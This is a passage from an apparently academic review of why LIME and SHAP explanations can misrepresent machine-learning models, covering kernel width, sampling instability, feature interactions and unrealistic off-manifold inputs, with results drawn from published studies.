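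LIME's kernel width plays the same role as h, so it determines how large a change the explanation can describe. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that a loan applicant can use a surrogate to estimate how the score would change with €5,000 more income, but that the estimate is reliable only for small changes. A participant in a simulation test can't control the size of the change. The new input may differ from the explained one in several features at once, and a width that suits one test item can be wrong for the next.

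### When the neighbourhood is too narrow

For x³, shrinking the range eventually gives the true slope, but real LIME can fail as the range shrinks. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) showed this in *S-LIME* with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on measurements of wine. They found no stated reason for the software's default width for tables, which is 0.75. At a width of 0.1, every score in the explanation of one wine was zero. The ranking of the features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100.

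The zeros arise because LIME generates the altered copies without regard to the width, before weighting them by closeness. If the width is very small, nearly all the weight falls on the original input, and the best fit to a single point is a constant, which gives every feature a score of zero. A reader who sees a zero therefore can't tell whether the model ignores the feature or the neighbourhood is effectively empty.

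Large numbers of features cause the opposite problem. Distances between points become more alike as features are added, so the closeness weights stop separating nearby copies from distant ones. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, it gave almost every feature a similarly small score.

Gaudel and colleagues also measured how well LIME fits at the best width for each dataset and model, meaning the width with the highest average R-squared. The table gives those averages for two datasets: medical records used to predict diabetes, and COMPAS, which contains records about US criminal defendants.

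| Model that LIME explained | Diabetes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Small neural network | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.30 |

On COMPAS, LIME's surrogate missed more than half of the variation in every model's output, even at the best single width. This is most striking for logistic regression, which is only a weighted sum passed through a smooth curve. For image classifiers, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.58. None of these datasets appeared in the experiments on human prediction, so the figures show that LIME often fits badly, but not that the bad fit made participants worse at predicting the models.

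Gaudel and colleagues proposed drawing the copies from a continuous neighbourhood whose size is the width, so a narrow width still leaves plenty of useful samples. For logistic regression on COMPAS, R-squared rose from 0.42 to 1.00. Part of that rise may reflect an easier test, because each surrogate is compared with the model in its own neighbourhood. But the explanation also recovered a larger share of the truly important features, up from 0.52 to 1.00, which an easier test cannot explain.

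The remedy does not work on text, because there is no halfway point between keeping a word and deleting it. It also made no difference for the random forest on COMPAS, which stayed at 0.30. A tree's output is a series of flat steps, so a small neighbourhood usually contains no change to describe, and a large one contains jumps that a line cannot fit. The best width also varied between inputs. It was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three inputs to one neural network.

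### Right features, wrong amounts

Poor fit might be tolerable if the scores still had the right proportions. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, checked this in the easiest case, a linear model. They derived the values that LIME's scores approach as the number of samples grows. Each score is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features the model ignores get a score near zero, so LIME identifies the right features.

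But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. In one of their examples, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. A unit change in either of the first two moves the output by 10, but LIME's scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second score became zero.

This happens because LIME's usual treatment of tables does not fit a line to the feature's values. It cuts each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, and the surrogate records only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula amounts to

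$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{in}} - \bar{x}_j^{\,\text{out}}\big)$$

where a_j is the model's true slope for feature j, and the two averages are the feature's weighted mean among copies inside the bin and among copies outside it. If these happen to coincide, the score is zero however steep the slope. Changing the width changes the weights, which shifts both averages.

Garreau and von Luxburg advise against giving much weight to the size of the coefficients, but a reader who sees scores of 11.4 and −4.1 would infer that the first feature has nearly three times the effect of the second.

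Their analysis covers a variant of LIME that measures closeness slightly differently from the standard software and omits the penalty term. A second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default version. For a linear model, the scores are again proportional to the coefficients. For models that divide the inputs into regions, as trees do, LIME produces artifacts that can mislead. LIME does better on text, because the text version doesn't use bins. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that for a linear text model, each word's score is about 1.36 times the word's actual contribution. Because this factor is the same for every word, it exaggerates every effect but preserves the proportions between them.

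### Interacting features

Interactions between features, like curvature, make a model depart from a straight line. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) studied interactions in a random forest that used age, sex and ticket class to predict whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. The forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of surviving. The table shows four explanations of that prediction. The last two add the boy's features one at a time in a fixed order and credit each feature with the resulting change in the prediction.

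| Explanation | Age | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Sex, then class, then age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Sex, then age, then class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 |

Second class lowers the boy's estimated chance by 7 percentage points if his age is still unknown, and raises it by 48 points once his age is known. Both numbers are right because being in second class helped children much more than it helped men, but a single score for class can't show this difference. SHAP averages over the possible orders and gives class a score of 0.24, which is not its effect in either order shown.

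LIME and SHAP give every feature opposite signs here. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute such differences to interactions, but part of the reason may simply be that LIME's scores refer to the probability of death. It would be odd for a model of the Titanic to predict that being male greatly improved a passenger's chance of survival. If the scores do refer to death, the signs agree, but the sizes still differ, since LIME ranks sex first and SHAP ranks it last.

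Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods therefore cannot all be describing the same thing, but the comparison does not show which of them is wrong.

Gosiewska and Biecek then searched for interactions in models of 28 public datasets. Their method reported at least one interaction in 715 of 1,400 explanations of random forests (51%). It also reported interactions in 205 of 1,400 explanations (15%) of models built to have none, and they attributed these to correlations in the data. Interactions are therefore common in ordinary models of tabular data, though the true rate is probably below 51%.

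The same limit may explain LIME's failure on the "bittersweet" film review, where changing three words with tiny scores flipped the prediction. Words in a sentence modify one another, and a separate score for each word doesn't capture that.

### Different explanations on different runs

LIME draws new altered copies on every run, so its scores carry sampling error like the results of an opinion poll. The standard error of a score, which is its typical distance from the value that unlimited samples would give, is roughly

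$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{s}{s_x\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of copies, s_x is the spread (standard deviation) of the feature among them, and s is the spread of the gaps between surrogate and model. A word that LIME deletes from half the copies has a spread of 0.5. If s is 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 copies and 0.006 with 5,000. The closeness weights make the real error somewhat larger, because distant copies count for less.

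The model always returns the same output for the same input, so the gaps measured by s come from the line's poor fit, not from random noise in the model. If the model's output were an exactly linear function of which features are present, any sufficiently varied sample would produce practically the same line. Poor fit is therefore both a fault in itself and a cause of instability between reruns.

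Sampling error can change the order of two features when the gap between their scores is not much larger than the error. Suppose the scores would be 0.10 and 0.08 with unlimited samples. The error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. With 100 copies it is 0.057, and the wrong feature ranks higher in 36% of runs. With 5,000 copies, these figures fall to 0.008 and 0.6%. Swapping two nearly equal features barely changes a reader's prediction unless one of them drops off the list. If LIME displays five features, the reader doesn't see the sixth and treats its effect as zero.

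Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in a different paper also called *S-LIME*, measured how often this happens. They ran LIME 20 times on the same input, with 1,000 copies per run, and calculated the overlap between the lists of top features. Overlap is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical lists have an overlap of 1. They tested a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements, and a neural network that predicted sepsis in intensive-care patients from 25 measurements taken at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. The table gives results for one tumour and one patient, before and after their remedy.

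| List compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, with remedy | Patient, LIME | Patient, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the tumour, the top three features were always the same, though two of them alternated in first place. For the patient, two lists of five typically shared only about two features. The patient's explanation was close to useless as a guide to which measurements mattered, and 1,000 copies are very few for estimating 600 weights. Using 5,000 copies, the default for text, would cut the error by more than half.

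LIME selects features one at a time, always adding the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. At each step, the remedy by Zhou and colleagues checks whether the top feature's margin over the runner-up would probably survive a new sample. If not, it increases the number of copies in proportion to the square of the shortfall, so a margin half as clear as required leads to four times as many copies. They capped the number at 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patients. Without a cap, two features with exactly equal effects would keep the program running forever.

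In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) present BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each score a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The true value is the score the method would reach with a very large number of altered copies of the input. In their tests, ranges computed from 100 copies contained the score computed from 10,000 copies 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. The number of copies needed for a given precision varied from 200 to 20,000 for different images of the digit 4, so no fixed default suits every input.

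Slack and colleagues also proved that as the number of samples grows without limit, the uncertainty about each score falls to zero, but the surrogate's estimated error settles at the error of the best-fitting straight line. In the x³ example, a million samples with h = 2 would give a slope of 2.4 on every run. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their sepsis network, where they doubt that a linear surrogate with a few features is suitable at all.

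### Measuring stability without measuring accuracy

Visani and colleagues proposed two indices, both from 0 to 100, to warn users when LIME's explanations change from run to run. The first measures the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The second measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap. They applied both to a model of loan defaults trained on records from several Italian financial institutions. For one borrower, the indices were high over ten runs with a good choice of kernel width and penalty, but low with a bad choice, which also made the explanations contradict each other.

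The second index is a lenient test. Intervals widen when samples are few, so if their formula is right, the intervals from two runs should overlap more than 99% of the time at any sample size. A high value means the runs differ no more than expected from sampling error, which may still be large enough to reorder the features.

The more serious limitation of all such measures is that, as Visani and colleagues acknowledge, LIME can give the same explanation on every run and still not match the model. Fixing the starting point of its random number generator, for example, makes LIME perfectly repeatable but no more accurate. Some researchers have replaced the random copies with real cases from the training data. This also gives the same explanation each time, but Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be bad where there are few real cases nearby.

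Improving LIME's fit to the model can make its explanations less stable. According to Gaudel and colleagues, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that narrower widths make LIME less stable because fewer copies carry any weight. It proposes looking for the most stable explanation that still fits the model acceptably near the input, as measured by R-squared. This makes the compromise explicit, but a user still has to decide how much misfit to accept.

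On small tables, rerun instability from random sampling is unlikely to explain why people gained so little in the prediction experiments. A participant normally sees only one explanation of each input, so they never see runs contradict each other, and the instability can do harm only through error in the scores shown. With 5,000 copies and a handful of features, that error is around 0.006 in the example above. The interaction in the loan model produced an error of 0.15, or 25 times as much. Random sampling could matter more on long texts or models with hundreds of features.

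### Sampling error in SHAP

Kernel SHAP also samples, but it samples combinations of features. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, computed its scores 250 times for a single prediction about a person's income and compared the results with the exact Shapley values. Almost all of the error was scatter from run to run (variance) rather than a consistent error in one direction (bias). More samples therefore bring the scores closer to the exact values. Covert and Lee proved that the variance of a slightly modified version shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, and their experiments suggested the same rate for the original.

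They also found a way to reduce the scatter that takes little computation. Whenever the program samples a combination of features, it also evaluates the opposite combination, in which the present features are absent and the absent ones are present. Each feature then appears in exactly one member of the pair, so all features appear equally often. *Shapley Values* (2025) proved that this pairing helps Kernel SHAP itself, and in one of its examples 256 samples were enough for very accurate estimates on average.

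SHAP does not need to sample combinations of features when a table is small. A model with five features has only 32 combinations, and the SHAP software evaluates roughly 2,000 by default. The forest-type and house-price models in the experiments on SHAP had five features each, so sampling cannot explain why people learned so little there. The choice of background data could still have affected the scores.

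TreeSHAP, a later version of SHAP by Lundberg and colleagues, calculates exact values for decision trees and random forests of any size. It follows the branches of each tree and tracks what proportion of all feature combinations would reach each end point. Because it doesn't run the model on every combination, computing time grows with the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with each added feature. The result is the same on every run, as long as absent features are treated the same way.

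TreeSHAP removes the sampling error but does not solve the problem with interactions. In the loan example, the scores that led to the wrong decision were already exact.

### Different explanations for nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability by searching for the largest change in explanation per unit of change in input. They first compared two simple classifiers on artificial data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of the linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network differed considerably between neighbouring points.

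On images of handwritten digits, slight random noise barely changed the network's confidence but altered the explanations, LIME's dramatically. LIME scores whole patches of an image and shows only a few, so a small change in the input can redraw or replace an entire patch. Methods that calculate scores from the network's gradients were generally more stable than LIME and SHAP. In the tests on tables and digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's search for the worst case tried 200 nearby inputs for the gradient methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. The true difference in stability is therefore probably larger than they measured.

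These results look damaging for someone who has to predict the model, because an explanation of one case helps with the next only if it carries over. But the instability may come from the model itself, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out. For example, the slope of x³ is 3 at x = 1 and 3.63 at x = 1.1. A perfect explanation would report these slopes, and would have an instability of 6.3 by their measure (a change of 0.63 over a distance of 0.1).

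Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations should leave out the model's erratic responses if the reader wants to understand the subject it was trained on, such as disease or credit risk, but include them if the reader wants to trace the model's outputs back to its inputs. Predicting the model belongs with the second purpose, because a person has to predict the erratic responses as well as the others.

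Theory supports the view that the model is partly responsible for unstable explanations. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that several methods, including SHAP, give similar explanations of similar inputs if the model is smooth enough. This is one reason some researchers train the model to be easier to explain. The result does not imply that an unstable explanation always reflects an unstable model.

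The settings of the method matter too. For a version of LIME that adds continuous noise to the input, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that the explanation can change by at most

$$\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

per unit of change in the input, where the numerator is the steepest slope of the model and σ is the width. Halving the width doubles this limit. The narrow neighbourhoods that reduce misfit therefore also permit larger differences between neighbours. That is only a ceiling, and actual explanations may vary much less.

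Some of the measured instability is also sampling error. If LIME draws new random copies for each of two neighbouring inputs, their scores will differ slightly even where the model behaves identically. Dividing that difference by the very small distance between the inputs makes it look large. Slack and colleagues applied Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure to their own methods, which used the same number of copies as ordinary LIME and SHAP but chose them more efficiently. This improved stability by 53% on average. The models had not changed, so at least part of the original instability must have come from the sampling.

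Stability can be a misleading way to judge explanations, because the least stable method can also be the most accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose formulas give the true contribution of each feature. LIME was the least stable of the three, but its scores were the closest to the true contributions.

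## The first view continued: explanations computed from unrealistic inputs

The errors described so far can occur even if every altered copy is an input the model might really receive. But many of the copies that LIME and SHAP run the model on combine feature values in ways that real data rarely does. Researchers call these copies off-manifold inputs because they lie outside the "manifold", the small region of possible inputs that contains the real ones. If the model behaves differently outside that region, an explanation can match its behaviour on the altered copies and still mislead people about real inputs.

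### Impossible rows and broken sentences

On tabular data, LIME alters each feature independently of the others. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes the effect on census records used to predict income. Programs often store a person's occupation as a set of yes/no columns, one for each occupation. If LIME treats these columns as separate features, it produces people with two occupations or none. A user can prevent this by telling LIME to treat occupation as one feature with several possible values. But LIME still draws each feature separately, so it may create a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

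Kernel SHAP replaces the absent features with values from a row of the background data. These values are consistent with one another because they come from one real person, but they may not be consistent with the features it keeps.

Suppose a table has ten yes/no features that always agree, so that half of the real rows are all ones and half are all zeros. LIME draws each feature separately, so on average only 2 in 1,024 of its rows could really occur. SHAP does better because it mixes the row being explained with background rows. If the explained row is all ones, the half of the background rows that are also all ones give a realistic result, and the half that are all zeros give an impossible mixture. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the general rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If d underlying factors generate n features with little noise, real rows obey n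 − d constraints, and mixed rows generally break them. Here one factor generates ten features, so real rows obey nine constraints.

When LIME is applied to text, it deletes words at random, which breaks up sentences. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". A person can still guess what that means, but longer sentences with half their words missing are often unintelligible. Putting a placeholder in each gap keeps the remaining words in position, but the model may never have classified text with placeholders before.

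### Behaviour that training does not determine

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training examples. These don't include off-manifold inputs, so training doesn't correct strange outputs for such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". SHAP blacks out random pixels to explain a photograph of a dog, so its scores would partly reflect this tendency.

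Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use an even simpler case. Someone trains a language model to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with a placeholder. The score of the word "good" is then

$$f(\text{good}) - f(\text{placeholder})$$

The training data contain no label for the placeholder, so the second term depends mostly on the model's random starting weights and the designer's settings. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the placeholder 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The word's score is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even if the two models agree on every real word. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation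 to reflect what the model learned from data, and that accidents of training should not affect it.

Real text models have behaved oddly on such inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage. When they cut the question down to the word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words.

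On the task with Tesla's question, human readers scored 80.6 out of 100 with the original questions and 31.7 with the shortened ones. These readers were answering the questions themselves, not predicting the model, but the result suggests that they would predict it poorly on the shortened ones if they assumed it reads as they do. The models are older than those now in use, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

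Explanation methods are not necessarily at fault for this. In another example, the question was where a football team, the Broncos, had practised, and "Broncos" was the first word removed. An explanation based on deleting single words would not highlight it. Feng and colleagues point out that such an explanation would correctly describe a badly behaved model, since the model's answer did not depend on the team's name.

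### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

There are two main ways to define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Independent filling, on the left, draws the absent features from the background data regardless of the present features' values. Conditional filling, on the right, draws them only from cases that share those values. If the present feature is an age of 17, independent filling can add a doctorate, which conditional filling would almost never do. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the conditional formula. Independent filling is their practical shortcut, and it was still the default when Patel tested the software in 2026. Sarpong and Commey note that the two formulas agree only if the features are statistically independent.

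Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores the second feature. In the data the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The prediction to explain is for (1,1), where the output is 1. The table shows the value of each set of present features.

| Features present | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
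|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is present. Independent filling then draws x₁ as 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average output is 0.5. Half of these draws produce the impossible input (0,1). Conditional filling sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 1, so the output is 1.

With independent filling, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional filling, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the average over the two orders is

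$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$$

Both calculations are exact, but each can mislead a reader about this model. Suppose people in a counterfactual test must predict the output when x₂ changes to 0 and x₁ stays at 1. The output stays at 1. Someone who subtracts the independent score for x₂, which is 0, predicts this correctly, while someone who subtracts the conditional score, 0.25, wrongly predicts a fall.

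By contrast, the independent scores can mislead a reader who predicts real cases. Suppose a new record shows x₂ = 0, but the entry for x₁ is missing or the reader overlooks it. Because the two features always agree, the reader can still work out the exact output from x₂. The conditional scores at least show that x₂ carries information. The independent score of 0 suggests that x₂ is useless, and a reader who believes this can do no better than guess the average.

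In this example, the choice of filling makes no difference to a reader who sees both features of a real case, because the two features change together in real cases and each pair of scores adds up to 0.5. Participants in simulation tests normally see every feature, so independent filling should harm them less than the phrase "impossible inputs" suggests, provided the model behaves sensibly on those inputs.

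In this example, the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 return the same output for every real case, so no amount of real data can distinguish them. Independent filling gives them different scores at (1,1): 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. Conditional filling gives 0.25 and 0.25 for all three. Frye and colleagues prefer conditional filling because it gives identical explanations for models that behave identically on real data. But someone asked to predict the output for (1,0) needs to know which of the three models is in use, and the conditional scores do not show this.

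### The dispute over which filling is correct

Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is correct and that Lundberg and Lee's theory was mistaken. A model's inputs cause its output, and an operator can set one input and leave the others alone, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To measure an input's effect, we should therefore break its statistical ties to the other inputs. Conditional filling fails their basic test because it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

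Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warning that Kernel SHAP may give completely wrong answers when features are strongly related. They developed several ways to fill in features conditionally. In one simulation, they fitted a linear model to three features and varied the correlation between them. Ordinary Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but all the conditional methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

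The strength of this evidence against the standard software depends on what counts as an error. Take the linear model f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1,0), independent filling gives scores of 1 and 0. Conditional filling gives 1.4 and −0.4, because once x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ = 0 is lower than expected. Aas and colleagues treated the conditional scores as the truth, so they would count ordinary SHAP as wrong by 0.4 on each feature. But a linear model follows the same rule for all inputs, so the error they measured in this simulation cannot come from strange behaviour on unrealistic ones.

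In experiments on linear models, Janzing and colleagues found that independent filling was more accurate. They took the true score to be the feature's slope times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent filling gives for a linear model. Each side therefore judged accuracy by its own definition of the right answer.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the question. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional filling gave it credit, although the model did not use it, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. This would mislead someone who wanted to change the model's output, but it could help someone discover that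 a model indirectly relies on a feature its designers left out.

They then compared the two kinds of filling on two tasks. In the first, a model estimated the risk that a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and worked down the ranking, setting as many as ten features to their average values. Estimated risk fell much further when they used the ranking from the independent scores. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They found more of the 40 with conditional scores than with independent ones.

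Predicting a particular model is closer to the loan task, but the loan result doesn't show how well SHAP works when inputs are unrealistic. The loan model was linear in the log odds (a rescaled probability). For such a model, the independent score equals the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average, so independent filling was certain to do better. Chen and colleagues show convincingly that the two kinds of score suit different purposes, but their linear models could not behave erratically on unrealistic inputs.

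### How far ordinary models are affected

Researchers need nonlinear models to find out whether this misbehaviour matters. Frye and colleagues tested a standard program for detecting outliers (cases that do not fit the general pattern). They generated sets of 10,000 rows, each row with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. The program separated the two groups perfectly.

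Such a row is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted a SHAP explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong on the least noisy data and two thirds on the noisiest. Conditional filling produced far fewer errors. Independent filling can mix a row of values near 0 with a row of values near 1, which creates a new outlier that the program flags. It therefore measured how the program responded to anomalies that SHAP had created.

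This is close to a worst case. The features were almost copies of one another, and an outlier detector, unlike a model that predicts income or house prices, is designed to react to unusual combinations of features.

The same paper includes a more ordinary test on four datasets. Frye and colleagues hid some features of real inputs, filled them in, and compared the model's average output with its output on the complete input. A lower error means the filled-in values better represent how the model behaves on real inputs. The table shows the mean squared errors for independent filling and for the better of two conditional methods.

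| Data | Independent | Conditional | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 0.0344 | 0.0250 | 27% |
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0441 | 30% |
| Age of abalone (a sea snail) | 0.0647 | 0.0200 | 69% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0121 | 73% |

The test favours conditional filling, which has the lowest possible error by definition. No method can reach zero error, because the hidden features matter. The differences between datasets are more informative. The abalone data contain four weights and three lengths for each animal, and these are so tightly linked that random mixtures of them are very unrealistic. Neighbouring pixels of a digit are also linked, and the network gave sensible outputs on mixed images only when a very large share of the pixels came from the original. On income records, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell only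 from about 0.19 to 0.16.

Income data is also where LIME seems to have helped people most, while it gave them no measurable benefit on text, where deleting words produces very odd inputs. We would expect this pattern if unrealistic inputs were part of the reason explanations fail. But it is at most weak evidence, because text also differs from tables in its length and in how strongly its features interact, and Frye and colleagues measured SHAP's filled-in values, not LIME's scores.

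Calculating SHAP values exactly does not remove the problem. In the drug-use data, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's exact scores, averaged over many predictions, roughly followed those from independent filling. An explanation can therefore be free of sampling error and still rest on combinations of feature values that real data would not contain.

### Explanations that look harmless

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can exploit off-manifold inputs to disguise how a classifier works. The classifier's explanations look harmless, although its decisions on real inputs depend on something else, such as a person's race.

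There is therefore no limit to how far an explanation from these methods can depart from a model's real behaviour. Some usual safeguards would not reveal the problem. Local fidelity measured on LIME's own altered copies may look excellent, because the surrogate can match the classifier closely on those copies. Rerunning the method with more samples would make the misleading scores more precise. This result is a serious concern for auditors who rely on LIME or SHAP to check a model whose supplier has a reason to hide its behaviour.

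The result from Slack and colleagues is much weaker evidence about why people in the prediction experiments gained so little. It proves that an explanation can be completely separate from a model's behaviour, but it does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a separation. The models in those experiments were not built to deceive the participants. Slack and colleagues also studied the content of the explanations, not the predictions people would make from them.

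If explanations were so deceptive that they pointed to entirely the wrong features, people who trusted them should also predict the model less accurately than people without them. Most experiments found little change in accuracy, and the clearest fall was in Schoenegger and colleagues' test of LIME. Helpful and harmful explanations could cancel out in an average, but nothing in the results requires explanations to be entirely wrong about the features.

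SHAP's scores can also change when the decision doesn't in an ordinary model, though this is a milder problem. Patel trained a random forest on the census income data. Without changing the forest, he rounded people's ages to the middle of broad age bands before the forest received them, and compared SHAP's explanations of 120 people with and without the rounding. The predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of them, depending on the bands. But in 45% to 94% of cases, the class stayed the same while the scores changed more than they normally would between reruns.

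A participant who has to predict only the class would therefore have seen quite different scores for the same answer. However, the ranking of the features hardly changed, and some of the change in the scores could be accurate, because the underlying probabilities may have moved without crossing the threshold.

### Unrealistic test questions

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can reply that people in simulation tests also have to predict the model on unrealistic inputs. The edits in a counterfactual test often produce inputs that would not occur naturally, like the machine-edited film reviews in Hase and Bansal's experiment. If two features always agree in the data and people must predict the model's output for (1,0), they have to predict its off-manifold behaviour, and a method that never evaluates the model on such inputs cannot help them.

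Hase and colleagues concede a point that supports this reply. When someone replaces a word and one particular trained model's confidence drops, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. A model trained to handle such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. Strange outputs on broken text are therefore facts about the model that a person may have to predict.

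The reply works best when the test changes inputs in the same way as the explanation method. If both delete words, for example, the explanation comes from inputs much like the test item. But Hase and Bansal's test replaced words with related ones, while LIME deletes them. Both kinds of input are unrealistic, and training does not constrain the model's behaviour on either, so its response to a sentence with gaps may reveal little about its response to one with odd substitutes.

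The reply also does not cover forward simulation, which normally uses unedited inputs. In these tests, off-manifold behaviour matters only because it distorts the explanations. If this distortion were the main reason for the small gains, LIME should help less in forward tests than in counterfactual ones. Hase and Bansal's estimates of LIME's effect in the two tests were nearly equal, but too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference.

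Most of the experiments on tabular data also used only five features. Five features can still be combined in impossible ways, but they have fewer constraints to break than the hundreds of pixels in an image. The size of the effect in those models is unknown but would be easy to measure by repeating Frye and colleagues' comparison on them.

### Sampling closer to the data

One remedy is to run the model only on realistic inputs. For SHAP this means conditional filling, which requires an estimate of how the absent features depend on the present ones. Aas and colleagues tried several methods. One assumes that the features follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, whose conditional distribution has a known formula. Another makes no such assumption and gives more weight to background rows that resemble the input on the present features. This second method worked very well when few features were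 present, but the first did better when there were more, because few background rows match on many features at once. They therefore also combined the two, using the second method when three or fewer features were present and the first when there were more.

Frye and colleagues used neural networks to handle larger inputs. One method trains a network to generate realistic values for the absent features, and the same network can be used to explain many models that use the same data. The other trains a network to estimate the original model's average output directly from the present features. This second method was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model, but its network has to be trained again for every new model. With both methods, the explanation depends on a second model, whose errors affect the scores.

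The worked example also suggests that conditional scores can worsen people's answers to "what if only this changes?", even though they may improve people's idea of which features carry information about real cases. Adopting conditional filling to help people in a counterfactual test could therefore easily lower their accuracy.

Mihaila and colleagues fill the gaps that LIME leaves in text with fluent wording. Their method chooses which words to keep in each copy of the text, and a language model replaces the rest. The new words are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half of the copies and change it in the other half. LIME's usual weighted regression then produces the scores. An earlier method had a language model paraphrase the whole text, but a paraphrase changes many things at once, so the regression cannot isolate the effect of each change.

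They tested the method on 150 texts, 50 each from collections of film reviews, abusive posts and ungrammatical sentences. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a word people had marked as important scores higher than an unmarked one. The method beat ordinary LIME by 34% on reviews, 87% on abusive posts and 135% on grammar. But it reached only 0.68 on reviews and 0.60 on grammar, where random scoring would get 0.5.

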